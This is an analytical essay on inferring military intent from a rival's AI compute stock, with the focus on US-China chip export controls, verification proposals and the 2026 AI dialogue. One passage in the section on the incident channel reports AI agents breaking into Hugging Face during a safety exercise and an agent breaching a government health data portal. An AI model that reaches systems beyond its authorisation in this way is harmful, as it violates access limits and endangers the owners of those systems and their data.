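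Hardening is a more promising sign. If a state buried a large cluster in a mountain and surrounded it with air defenses, a commercial explanation would be difficult to believe, because a company gains little from protecting its servers against missiles. This is the closest equivalent to putting a rocket in a silo, which a missile force needs to survive an attack. But an army can train a model in peacetime without a bunker, so the absence of hardening shows very little. Hardening could also become less informative if companies began protecting ordinary data centers because they expected attacks.

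Secret military work generally requires isolation from public networks, but so does the work of some civilian users, such as a bank or a company protecting an unreleased model. An outside observer might see that few fiber-optic cables reach a site, but couldn't see a software partition separating one group of servers from the rest. A large site with no public connection and no known commercial customer would still deserve a closer look.

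The customers are the most informative clue, because in Hickey's account the user determines whether a system is civilian or military. They are also the hardest clue to observe, since a military customer can rent compute through a contractor or a university. The customer list can change overnight without any change to the hardware.

Several clues together could still help an analyst identify a military site. Suppose satellite images showed a buried cluster on a military base, procurement records named a missile research institute as its operator, and no company advertised computing there. An analyst could reasonably call that site military. Huawei announced its Horinger site publicly, and as far as outsiders know, the site is not buried, on a military base or run by a missile research institute. The analyst could say that Horinger is probably mostly commercial. She couldn't rule out that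 some of its 81,000 H100-equivalents were working for the armed forces, and 1% of the chips at a commercial site of that size could do a large amount of military work.

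## What a compute stock says about intent

By this point the official in Washington has an estimate of China's compute, a rough idea of what it could do for the armed forces, and a guess about who uses it. She still doesn't know whether China is security-seeking or expansionist, and satellite images can't show her. But she can consider how well each fact fits each kind of state, and revise her view only as far as the fact justifies.

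### Signals and indices

Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about how states form impressions of each other, distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action, such as a diplomatic note or a promise, that gets its meaning from an understanding between the two sides. A dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. An index is something that observers trust more because they believe it is tied to what a state can do or wants to do, which makes it hard to fake.

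If Beijing announced that Horinger served weather forecasters, that would be a signal. The heat leaving the cooling towers is an index, because producing it takes either working computers or a very wasteful deception. It shows how much computing goes on there, but the official can learn almost nothing from it about what China's leaders want. Jervis also warned that states learn which indices their rivals watch and then manipulate those indices. For example, an owner who knows that analysts look for moving fans can run fans over an empty hall.

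In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon explained how costs can make a government's threats believable. A government can sink costs, for instance by moving an army to the border, which it has to pay for whether or not war follows. Or it can tie its own hands with a public vow, which takes little to make but would embarrass its leader in front of voters if he backed down. A government that didn't mean the threat would be less willing to do either.

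How much an official can learn about a rival's intent from an observation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the rival is expansionist than if it is security-seeking. If the ratio is 1, the official learns nothing about intent, however much the rival spent. A large data center can cost billions of dollars, but it also earns money from customers, so a security-seeking state might want one nearly as much as an expansionist state would.

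### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for China, the United States or any other state.

Suppose the official starts out believing there is a 30% chance that a rival is expansionist. She then learns that it has a large compute stock. She thinks an expansionist state would build one with a probability of 0.9, and a security-seeking state with a probability of 0.7, because AI is worth having anyway. Out of 100 such rivals:

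- **Expansionist, with a large stock:** 30 × 0.9 = 27
- **Security-seeking, with a large stock:** 70 × 0.7 = 49
- **Chance that a rival with a large stock is expansionist:** 27 ÷ (27 + 49) ≈ 36%

The news has raised her belief that the rival is expansionist from 30% to 36%. Suppose she had instead learned that the rival has an isolated, hardened cluster reserved for its military. She gives this a probability of 0.5 for an expansionist state and 0.1 for a security-seeking one. Out of 100 possible rivals, 15 would be expansionist and have such a cluster, and 7 would be security-seeking and have one, so her belief would rise from 30% to 15 ÷ 22, or about 68%. The likelihood ratio is 5 for the cluster and about 1.3 for the compute stock.

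Two analysts can agree on all of these probabilities and still reach different conclusions, because they started with different beliefs:

| Belief beforehand that the rival is expansionist | After learning of a large stock | After learning of the military cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 30% | 36% | 68% |
| 60% | 66% | 88% |

A small stock would be more informative than a large one. With the same numbers, only 3 of the 30 expansionist rivals would have a small stock, compared with 21 of the 70 security-seeking ones, so the probability the official assigns to an expansionist rival would fall from 30% to 12.5%. But neither the United States nor China is likely to keep its stock small.

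### Evidence with a common cause

The official could easily become too confident by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose she also learns that the military cluster has its own air defenses and that all its staff have security clearances. Taken alone, each of these facts might also be five times as likely for an expansionist state. If she multiplies the three ratios, her estimate rises from 30% to 98%.

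That would be a mistake, because all three facts follow from one decision to build a protected military site. Any kind of state that makes that decision will almost certainly guard the site and vet the staff. Her belief should therefore stay near 68%. For each new fact, she has to estimate how likely it is for each kind of state, given everything she already knows.

One report can also draw on another. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2026 report cites CSET's study of Chinese procurement documents, so the two shouldn't count as separate findings about Nvidia chips.

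A rival's computing purchases sometimes rise because of a worldwide trend that has nothing to do with its intentions. Worldwide sales are growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a rival that only doubled its purchases in a year would be growing more slowly than the market, even if the increase looked like preparation for something.

Protection against theft is another innocent cause, and it makes civilian sites look military. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a RAND study, describes five levels of security for a trained model's files. The top level, meant to stop the most capable states, requires strict physical security and computers cut off from outside networks. If American laboratories followed this advice to keep out Chinese spies, analysts in Beijing would see isolated, heavily guarded data centers.

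Fear of attack can have the same effect, because the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect would give even a security-seeking state a reason to harden its sites. Suppose that, for these reasons, the probability that a security-seeking state has an isolated, hardened cluster is 0.4, and that the official can't tell whether the user is military. Learning of the cluster would then raise her belief from 30% to only 35%. The jump to 68% depends heavily on knowing who the user is, which is what satellite images are worst at showing.

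### Planning against capability alone

Some scholars would advise the official not to try to infer intent at all. John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, because they can't see into leaders' minds the way they can see and count weapons. Even if a state knew what its rival wanted today, it couldn't know what the rival would want in ten years. He concludes that great powers have to assume the worst and gain as much power as they can.

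Charles Glaser replies in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) that a state has to choose a policy without being certain of a rival's intentions, so a probability is useful. Treating every rival as an enemy can also bring on the security dilemma with a rival that only wants to be safe.

Suppose, for illustration, that failing to arm against an expansionist rival does 10 units of harm and arming needlessly against a security-seeking one does 4. Arming is then the better choice if the chance that the rival is expansionist is above 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%. If failing to arm does 100 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 4%, and the official should arm at every belief in the table. Mearsheimer's advice therefore makes most sense if misplaced trust is nearly always a catastrophe, while Glaser's makes more sense if a state can survive the mistake and correct it.

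Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), explains how a state can lower its rival's estimate of how likely it is to be expansionist. It has to make a concession large enough that an expansionist state would refuse to make it, but small enough that a security-seeking state would survive if its rival exploited it. His main example is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan, announced large cuts to his forces in Europe and let the governments of Eastern Europe fall. Western leaders came to trust him because a Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would hardly have made those concessions.

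Planning against capability alone is also harder with compute than with tanks. A tank is already a military capability, but the official would have to guess how much of a rival's civilian compute would go to its armed forces, which depends partly on the rival's intent. If she assumed all of it would, she would be counting chips used to select advertisements as weapons. Officials in Beijing who made the same assumption would have to plan against the 71% of the world's AI compute that five American companies own.

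Governments don't necessarily weigh evidence the way these theories suggest. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses archives and interviews to examine how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and on information that fitted what they already believed. Intelligence agencies gave more weight to the adversary's military inventory, which they were organized to count.

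British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in 1938 and wrongly concluded from his personal impressions that he could rely on Hitler's word. Ronald Reagan's impressions were more accurate, and he came to trust Gorbachev while American intelligence analysts were still concentrating on Soviet forces. Three cases can't show which method is better, but they suggest that an estimate of chips will influence agencies more than presidents. When they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump told Xi Jinping that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we'll never have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

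### What a state could do to be read correctly

A security-seeking state can use the same reasoning to choose its own behavior. It should look for a measure that it can accept but an expansionist state can't. It also has to consider what the measure would reveal, because proof of how many chips the state holds won't satisfy a rival worried about who uses them.

| Measure | What it mainly reveals | Could an expansionist state adopt it cheaply? |
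|---|---|---|
| Declared stocks | Stock | Yes |
| Chip location checks | Stock, and whether chips have moved | Mostly yes |
| Separate military clusters | User, for the clusters it declares | Yes, if it can also rent commercial chips in secret |
| Workload reports | Use | Yes, unless auditors can check them |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | User | Yes, if its government controls the companies |
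| Inspections | Stock and use, and sometimes user | No, if inspectors can go anywhere |

A state gives up little by declaring its stock when companies already advertise their data centers. Suppose 90% of security-seeking states and 80% of expansionist ones would do so. A declaration would then lower the official's belief that the state is expansionist from 30% to about 28%. The state could also omit a site that holds tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

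Chip location checks would make a false declaration harder. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne describe a check in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers together can narrow down the area. This would help expose smuggling, but an expansionist state could leave its chips where it said they were and use them for military work.

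A state that built a separate military cluster in order to be open about its military work might alarm its rival. In the worked example, learning of such a cluster raised the official's belief to 68%. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing to keep their military AI on declared sites. Both kinds of state would then have such sites, so the official could stop treating their existence as a warning and watch how large they were and how fast they grew. She would still need some assurance that the armed forces weren't also renting from commercial data centers.

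Workload reports would list what the chips had been used for, such as each large training run. Auditors could check a report by repeating part of a run on chips they trust and comparing the results. They would be more likely to detect large hidden jobs than small ones. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example can do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If auditors could account for 99% of that, a secret training run that used a third of the total would be obvious. But the missing 1% would be 3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to fine-tune a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens 5,000 times. Auditors could therefore detect a hidden attempt to train a leading model, but they would probably miss an existing model being adapted for an army.

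Most proposals for checking AI agreements do little to identify who is using the compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them, nearly all from 2025. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of where chips are, but only three include rerunning declared workloads, and only two would require compute providers to check who their customers are. The proposals are meant to prevent catastrophically dangerous AI, which could be just as dangerous if a company built it as if an army did. A government that adopted one of them might learn a great deal about its rival's largest training runs and still not know which chips were being used for military work.

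Inspections would reveal the most. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors with continuous access, supported by tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, could prevent violations at the sites they know about. If doubts remained, the inspectors could have the power cut off. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether this is technically possible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. A government would raise these objections because inspectors would also learn about everything else in the building.

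That makes it difficult to interpret a refusal. Suppose 20% of security-seeking states and 5% of expansionist ones would accept thorough inspections. If a rival accepted, the official's estimate of the probability that it is expansionist would fall from 30% to about 10%. If it refused, her estimate would rise only to 34%, because most states of both kinds would refuse. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the refusal as proof of expansionist aims.

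*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET report on AI and costly signals by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, discusses two kinds of cost besides Fearon's two. Installment costs are those a state commits to keep paying in the future, and reducible costs are those it pays at once but can partly recover through its later actions. One of the report's examples of an installment cost is keeping account of how data centers use their AI chips.

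Signaling in installments suits compute well because it partly addresses Mearsheimer's point that states cannot be certain of each other's future intentions. A declaration made in 2026 is weak evidence about what the government of 2036 will intend. If a state submitted to a new check every month, its rivals would at least notice when it stopped.

### The comparison with the INF Treaty

Hickey looks for a model in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. Hickey thinks the treaty was possible because the two governments agreed that these weapons were destabilizing and were confident they could identify each other's. The inspections also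 gave each side enough information without exposing too many other secrets. The treaty lasted until 2019.

A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and continued to assemble the permitted SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage. American inspectors stationed at the factory gate X-rayed the canisters coming out to check that they didn't hold SS-20s. This worked because the two missiles were different inside. An X-ray wouldn't show which of two identical racks of H100s an army was using.

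The treaty also provided some evidence of intent because the missiles had no civilian use. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846, and each side gave up only military power. An expansionist state would have been more reluctant to do that. Destroying a million AI chips would mainly hurt a state's own companies, hospitals and laboratories, so even a state that only wanted security would probably refuse.

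Hickey suggests four approaches that draw on the treaty without copying it: red lines for military competition, more information sharing, better remote monitoring, and limits on weapons platforms. A red line might, for example, prohibit models that can copy themselves. For monitoring, he suggests that foundation models could help analysts combine satellite images with other sensor data, which would make faking harder because a state would have to fool every sensor at once.

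Hickey's most original proposal is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. In his version, states would test each other's models with standard evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out harmful behavior. Allies might try it first.

Such tests would reveal capability more than intent, and they would be least useful in the cases that most worry a rival. Anybody can already test a public model, but Hickey acknowledges that unreleased and military models are a harder problem because states may want to keep the results secret. An expansionist state could offer its second-best model for testing and withhold its best.

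Limits on weapons platforms would be more revealing, because a state that accepted them while planning a war would lose missiles or warships it needed. Hickey says it would be hard to confirm which model a weapon was running, since its owner can easily change the software, but a limit on the weapons themselves wouldn't require knowing the model. The official might learn more about what China intends to do with its compute by watching its shipyards and missile factories than by watching Horinger.

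### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have begun talking about AI, though not about measures like these. On September 25, 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. It called the latter the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

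US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch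 a major military operation without a human involved.

The evidence for this agreement is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

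In Jervis's terms, the agreement is a signal, and an expansionist state could send it as easily as a security-seeking one. The expansionist state might even want to keep its promise to leave humans in command, since no government wants a machine to start a war for it. Putting the agreement in writing would constrain the two leaders a little more, but it wouldn't help the official judge what a data center is for, because an officer who approves every attack can use as many chips as one who approves none.

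The incident channel could be more useful, although it also has little to do with compute stocks. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. This has already happened in the West. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

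If the next target were a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered it. A message through the channel might persuade them that the attack was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the Americans would need to add evidence that is harder to fake, such as the company's records of what its agents did. Triolo says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

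Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The Shenzhen meeting didn't change much. The Straits Times reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips.

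Neither the aims the two governments announced in September nor those Bessent described in November included declared stocks, chip location checks or visits to data centers. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

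## How the United States and China have read each other's compute

Long before foundation models existed, American officials were trying to work out what China used its computers for. Since the 1990s they have repeatedly decided which computers and chips American companies may sell to China, and they have usually published their reasons. China has had few advanced chips to withhold, so its views appear mostly in its responses to American rules.

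### Supercomputers and nuclear weapons

In 1996 the US Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers and limited the power of the computers that companies could sell to each tier without a license. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kot (2025), gives the limits for China as 7,000 million theoretical operations per second for civilian buyers and 2,000 million for military buyers, both of which an ordinary phone now exceeds.

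Nuclear weapons were a major worry because China carried out its last nuclear test in July 1996, and a state that no longer tests its warheads can simulate explosions on a computer instead. In 1997 American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer had gone to a military research institute in Changsha, although the stated buyer was civilian. This was good evidence that a computer could reach the Chinese military through a civilian buyer, but it didn't show that anyone was using the computer to design warheads.

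The limits were based on the assumption that officials could usually tell civilian buyers from military ones. Under a 2007 rule that kept this assumption, the United States would generally approve sales for civilian use and refuse those that would make a "direct and significant contribution to Chinese military capabilities". Kot reports that about $22.6 billion of American exports to China in 2020 involved controlled dual-use technology, and that 98% of that amount was exported without a license.

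In February 2015 the Commerce Department added supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply. It also listed the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. The university had used American processors to build two supercomputers, including Tianhe-2, then the fastest in the world. The department said it believed the two machines were being used for work on nuclear explosives.

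In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Chinese supercomputing centers whose machines it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. US officials knew who had built the machines and whose processors they used, but published no evidence of the nuclear work. The restriction also affected the centers' civilian users, such as university researchers. In 2016 China unveiled a faster supercomputer that ran on Chinese processors, and in 2021 the department restricted exports to four more centers.

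### From named users to a whole country

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to all of China. The rule covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Officials justified the restriction by saying that the Chinese armed forces had used supercomputers to help design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to analyze battlefield effects. They also feared that advanced chips would improve military planning and autonomous weapons, and contribute to human rights abuses. Their evidence was about some military users of supercomputers, but the restriction applied to every user of advanced chips, including hospitals.

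Two export control specialists, Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, concluded that the US government now saw China's ability to make such technology as a danger in itself, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". Three weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had already said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That goal depends on how much computing each side has, and it would make sense even if China's military never used the chips.

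Nvidia then designed slightly slower chips for China that complied with the rule. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the bureau responded in October 2023 by replacing its test of the speed of connections between chips with a test of performance density, which compares a chip's processing performance with its size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries and listed 13 more organizations. The main new observation was that companies had found a way around the first rule, which gave little evidence of what Chinese buyers were doing with the chips.

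### The H20 and the H200

The H20 was Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip there, and Nvidia disclosed that officials were worried about H20s ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government reversed its position in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

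In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would deny licenses to export the H200 to China. Within nine months, the United States had gone from restricting the H20 to considering sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the peak speed. Nothing in the stated reasons suggests that officials had become more confident about telling civilian from military users.

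The January rule kept the existing bans on military users and required buyers to screen anyone using the chips remotely. It also capped China's purchases of each model at half the number shipped to American customers, and required exporters to show that sales to China would not make any American customer wait longer. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000. Those chips would add more than a quarter, measured by peak speed, to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts in China.

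The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States. This aim concerns the relative size of the two countries' computing stocks. A customer check could help keep H200 chips from military users, but the 50% cap would not show who was using the chips China received.

The rule also treated Chinese companies differently depending on where they wanted the chips. The government would review a company's request for H200s in Shanghai case by case, but would presumably refuse the same company's request for its data center in Malaysia. If the concern were only military access, one would expect the opposite, since Beijing could take over chips in Shanghai more easily.

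### Renting chips abroad

In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centers there could rent computing to Chinese firms that weren't allowed to buy the chips.

American officials previously treated such rentals as outside their rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity was not shipping the customer anything. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the bureau warned data centers' suppliers in May 2025 to consider the possibility of work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence when a data center trains a model for a company headquartered in China.

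The November 2026 rule requires a supplier to get a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit applies anywhere in the world, and data centers that share work count as one. The requirement no longer depends on suspicion of military work. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

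To calculate a chip's total processing performance, officials multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

- **One H100:** 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- **H100s within the limit:** 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

This figure is close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites from the news site TechCrunch. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

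At 40% utilization, 760 H100s would take more than 30 years to complete the large training run in the earlier example, which took 100,000 H100s 90 days. But they could fine-tune a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens in about half an hour. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to a company building a leading model, but it still allows the kind of work a military laboratory might do with a finished one.

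The rule does make an exception for one civilian use, the "commercial recommender systems" that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese company could apparently rent, without a license, thousands of chips to pick videos, but would need a license to rent the same chips to train a language model. To tell whether the exception applies, the data center's owner will have to know what its customer is doing with the chips.

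The bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to write the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

### Kot's explanation

In his thesis, Kot tries to explain why the United States moved from restricting particular users to restricting all of China. He argues that Vaynman, Volpe and Hickey concentrate too much on the technology. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's advanced chips, yet the United States doesn't treat those chips as a threat. In Kot's view, how easily an observer can tell civilian from military use also depends on which country has the technology.

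Kot proposes two criteria, state-business relations and civil-military integration. State-business relations are the degree to which private companies' interests are subordinate to the state's goals. If a government can easily pressure a company, a foreign observer has less reason to believe the company's chips will stay in civilian use. Civil-military integration is how far civilian and military industries share technology, factories and people. When the two are closely connected, an advance in one is more likely to reach the other. Kot therefore expects American controls to tighten as China scores higher on either criterion.

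He tests this with process tracing, which means following one case through time and looking for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its effect. In Mao's planned economy, the state controlled industry and put military needs first, and the United States kept a total embargo on China until 1971. In the 1980s the United States wanted a strong China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and even sold China some military equipment, so it had little need to tell civilian from military buyers.

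After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, the United States stopped selling arms to China but wanted to keep selling computers. China's reforms in the 1990s made this look feasible, since the government gave company managers more freedom and let smaller state firms become private. Kot thinks Western observers exaggerated the change because they expected China to become more like their own countries.

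Under Xi Jinping, the Communist Party strengthened its hold on private companies. Xi also promoted military-civil fusion, a policy of using civilian technology to modernize the armed forces. Kot argues that American officials concluded from these changes that checking one company at a time wouldn't work, because a new company could replace any they listed.

His best quantitative evidence is from the Entity List. In April 2025 it had 1,065 Chinese entries, just behind Russia's 1,083 and far ahead of the United Arab Emirates, in third place with 185. Kot collected the notices with a computer program and had a language model classify the reason for each one:

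| Reason for listing a Chinese entity | May 2019 | March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 | 580 |
| Diversion of goods to Russia | 2 | 132 | 130 |
| Other diversion | 48 | 139 | 91 |
| Human rights | 0 | 76 | 76 |

Military use accounts for 66% of the increase. The counts support Kot's claim that American officials increasingly associated Chinese companies with the armed forces, but they don't show that the officials were right. The notices for at least 471 entities mention "military modernization", while only 175 mention "military-civil fusion", the policy closest to Kot's theory.

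A court case shows how weak the evidence could be. In 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a separate list of companies with military ties, partly because it was investing in AI and fast mobile networks and because its founder had received a state award. Xiaomi sued, and a federal judge suspended the designation because he found the evidence inadequate. Kot reports that some analysts suspect the Pentagon then dropped the case to avoid revealing classified intelligence. If so, outsiders can't judge whether it had stronger evidence.

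Another problem is that Kot treats longer lists as evidence that officials found Chinese companies hard to classify, while also treating tighter controls as the result he wants to explain. Listing a company is itself a control, so the length of the list partly measures both cause and effect. His argument also fits the period before Xi imperfectly. China was already bringing civilian technology into its armed forces in the 1990s and 2000s, when American controls were loosening. Kot can say that officials didn't recognize what was happening, but then his explanation depends mostly on their perceptions.

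Kot acknowledges that a single case can't show whether the theory applies to other countries, and that hostility could cause both the controls and the belief that nothing in China is truly civilian. In a similar case, a 1909 declaration sorted wartime cargo by how useful it was for fighting, but governments abandoned the distinctions when the world wars began because any imports could free up resources for an enemy's army.

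The ideal test would compare two periods with equal hostility but different distinguishability, but Kot doubts that such periods exist. The H200 decision, which came after he finished the thesis, offers a rough alternative. The United States loosened its controls even though Xi hadn't abandoned military-civil fusion and the Chinese armed forces were still requesting Nvidia chips. Kot's two criteria may help explain why the United States applied controls to all of China in 2022, but not why it reconsidered in 2026.

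### Economic rivalry and the making of a threat

Economic rivalry is a simpler explanation. On this view, the United States restricts chips because it wants to stay richer and more advanced than China, and the military reasons help justify the policy. Scholars such as Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim argue that a leading state tends to cut a rising one off from technology that could help it catch up. Kot takes the possibility seriously. He points out that the United States clashed with Japan over technology in the 1980s even though the two were allies, and that Western governments put tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have little direct military use.

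The H200 rule fits this explanation well, because it put American customers first and limited China's share. So does the demand for 15% of H20 revenue, since a government that saw the chip mainly as a weapon component would be unlikely to ask for a share of the sales. But the exemption for recommender systems doesn't fit. These systems earn Chinese shopping and video companies a lot of money, so a government trying to hold back China's economy would have good reason to restrict them.

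Lupovici (2021), in *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*, asks how people come to see a dual-use technology as a threat. A missile looks dangerous to almost everyone, but someone has to argue that a civilian computer is dangerous. In Lupovici's account, officials and other speakers do this by giving particular reasons for fear, which win support for unusual measures against the rival. The rival's response then provides new reasons for fear.

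This can explain why policy changed when the chips did not. In April 2025 officials linked the H20 to supercomputers, which supported restricting it. By January 2026 they were presenting sales of the H200 as compatible with American leadership in AI. In November the threat was a loophole, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said closing it "sends a message to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). The Chinese government responded with its own threats.

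Calling a technology a threat is also risky for officials, because it can mobilize support at home but lead the rival to do the same, which may leave both sides less secure. Kot objects that this kind of account doesn't tell a government when such fears are justified. The objection matters here because the Chinese military has requested Nvidia chips, however American officials describe those requests. Lupovici's account is better at explaining why the requests led to a ban in one year and a quota in another.

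### How Beijing reads American policy

Beijing describes the American controls as economic coercion. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States was overstretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said the rule went against what Xi and Trump had agreed.

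Beijing saw the United States restrict shops and laboratories along with the armed forces, and inferred that the goal was to slow China's development. The breadth of the rules makes this suspicion reasonable, but a country might also restrict everyone because it couldn't tell civilian from military users. Neither ministry's statement, as these outlets report it, mentions the Chinese military's requests for the same chips.

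Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, puts more weight on American politics. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, he says that domestic pressure and power struggles between departments led the US to rush the rule, and that chip controls have become a tool for containing China. Global Times is a state newspaper, so it is likely to choose experts who agree with the government. Still, Doshi, who has served in the US government and has no reason to help Beijing's case, takes a similar view of the timing.

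China has also treated American chips as a possible security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had "backdoors" that would let outsiders track it or switch it off. American lawmakers had recently proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied the allegation, and the regulator published no proof. The regulator was inferring a danger from what the United States might require of Nvidia, much as American officials infer one from what China might require of Huawei.

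In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced its own civilian-military test, as part of limits on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmaking equipment needs. The ministry said it would generally refuse sales to foreign military users and would review case by case exports for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended these rules the following month as part of a trade truce. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the truce is due to expire in January 2027.

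Chinese officials say much less in public about how many chips the United States has. In the statements of November 2026, they complain about chips China can't get and don't mention the data centers in Texas or Tennessee. But Beijing has long been suspicious of what American technology is for. Its 2019 defense white paper says the United States is pursuing "absolute military superiority" through innovation. The political scientist Tai Ming Cheung, whose work Kot cites, finds that China has seen the American defense industry as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s.

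An analyst in Beijing would find plenty to support that suspicion in American announcements. When OpenAI and its partners launched the Stargate data center program in January 2025, OpenAI said the program would provide a "strategic capability" to protect the national security of America and its allies. That July, OpenAI was one of the four developers that won Pentagon contracts. These announcements are evidence of military work, but they don't show how much of it there is.

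### Kot's criteria applied to the United States

Kot examined only how Americans see China, and he calls this a weakness of his thesis. His criteria can be applied in the other direction:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **National strategy** | Military-civil fusion, under a central commission | The 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for agreements to give the Pentagon priority access to private computing in an emergency |
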